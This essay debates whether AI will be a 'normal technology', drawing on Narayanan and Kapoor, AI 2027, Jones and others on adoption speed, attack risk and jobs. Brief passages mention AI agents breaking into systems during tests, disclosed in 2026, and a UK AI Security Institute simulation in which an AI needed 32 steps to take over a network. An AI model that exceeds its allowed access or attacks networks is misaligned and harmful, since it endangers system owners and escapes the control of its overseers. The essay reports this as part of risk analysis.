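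Doubling the number of users in a year is still fast, however. Use of reasoning models also rose dramatically when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as evidence that companies must work hard to turn models into products. It is also evidence that one product change can sharply increase use even when a year of waiting for people to change their habits has not.

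A bigger reason to expect faster change is that a system able to do a whole job might need much less reorganisation around it. Unlike an electric motor, an AI that learned like a new employee could follow written instructions, ask what to do next, and use the same email and software as the person it replaced. Firms already know how to take on a remote contractor. The AI might also help with the reorganisation. But it would still need permission to practise medicine, someone would have to answer for its mistakes, and building a new hospital would still take years.

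Both sides accept much of this argument. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three co-authors who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. The three co-authors agreed that AI will be a broadly normal technology until such a system exists, because people can move to other tasks as machines take over some of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.

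Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about whether a laboratory can build an AI that is ready to do real jobs. They think a system will learn to do those jobs only by trying them and being corrected, which would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* expects automated AI research to overcome such obstacles quickly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will adapt while AI is still learning. But if an AI needed only a few weeks in an office to learn a job, learning by practice would not slow progress much.

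### Harm needs only one broken link

The obstacles that delay AI's benefits delay its harms much less. People have to improve nearly every weak link to produce much more, but Jones points out that breaking just one can do serious damage. He names the financial system and virology laboratories as possible targets.

However quickly AI found a new drug, patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, but trials would not delay someone who wanted to spread a dangerous virus. Jones points out that the world has managed nuclear weapons partly because so few people have them, and asks what would happen if AI gave everyone comparable power.

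The number of targets matters too. Suppose a country depends on ten vital systems, such as its payment network and its power grid, and attackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of bringing down each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one system goes down is about 18 per cent a year. If better AI raises the attackers' chance against each system to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one failure rises to 65 per cent, though daily life carries on as usual until an attack succeeds.

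However, failing at a single step can also stop an attack. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, an AI had to complete all 32 steps to take over the network. Countries can keep spare capacity so that losing one payment system doesn't stop all payments. Defenders can also use AI to find faults before attackers do.

But defence also depends on slow institutions. A hospital that takes two years to approve new software will take about as long to approve software that protects it, while a criminal needs nobody's approval. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, attackers may have the advantage for longer. The break-ins by AI agents during tests, disclosed in the summer of 2026, also count against the claim that harm comes only with deployment, because nobody had deployed those agents in the usual sense.

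Jones thinks society should spend far more on reducing such risks, even if growth stays ordinary for decades. American officials often value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 per cent of output every year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. He proposes a more modest sum, a third of 1 per cent of American output, or about $100 billion.

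### What a gradual average feels like

A change that is slow across the whole economy can be fast for the people it affects. If there were fifty occupations of equal size and AI took over one each year, only 2 per cent of workers would lose their occupation in any year, and most people's lives would carry on as before. But those 2 per cent would see their whole occupation disappear within twelve months.

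What happens to an occupation depends heavily on demand for its services. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. If this happened to 1,000 lawyers, each could handle ten times as many cases. They would all keep their jobs if lower prices brought in ten times as many cases, but if the number of cases only doubled, 200 lawyers could do all the work.

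Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Krass reports on a study by David Autor and Neil Thompson of two jobs in which computers took over routine work during the past 40 years. Accounting clerks kept the tasks that required judgement and training, so their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with simpler work, such as counting and weighing stock, so their pay fell while their numbers rose. Satellite navigation similarly opened driving work to many more people but made detailed knowledge of a city's streets less valuable, a loss to experienced taxi drivers that a count of driving jobs would not show.

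A firm may also adopt several tools at once after years of doing little because, as Gans points out, automating one task can make it worthwhile to automate the next. Young people may notice the change first, because an employer can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anybody. That would fit the findings of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who saw a large gap for young workers but no widespread displacement.

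Even people whose jobs are safe may feel that AI arrived suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor now think this is because a new AI ability reaches everyone on the same day, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to. Home internet access came gradually, as computers got cheaper and people tried it at work or at a friend's house. Before reaching this view, Narayanan and Kapoor put the feeling down to bias, since the change people are living through always seems larger than earlier ones.

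### Speed or final outcome?

"As usual" could mean that life will change slowly or that it will not change much in the end. The evidence on adoption mostly supports the first. The joint statement predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs. Nobody who signed it would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Yet they also thought AI might match the best people on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 even sooner, in September 2026, though only in one of its two set-ups.

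They differ much more about what comes later. When they signed, the three *AI 2027* authors put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. But they think AI could eventually automate most of the mental work people do now, just as engines took over most physical work. People would then mainly direct and control machines, as a crane operator does.

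Critics object to calling such a future normal. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035. But she thinks it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She argues that a slow start doesn't show that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. The economist Jones similarly says that taking 30 years instead of five doesn't make the final effect small. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

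Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe that final outcome. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. They admit that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if it is wrong, it will probably be completely wrong. A government that relied on their forecast would therefore need to watch the laboratories for signs of self-improvement, because adoption figures would show it only afterwards.
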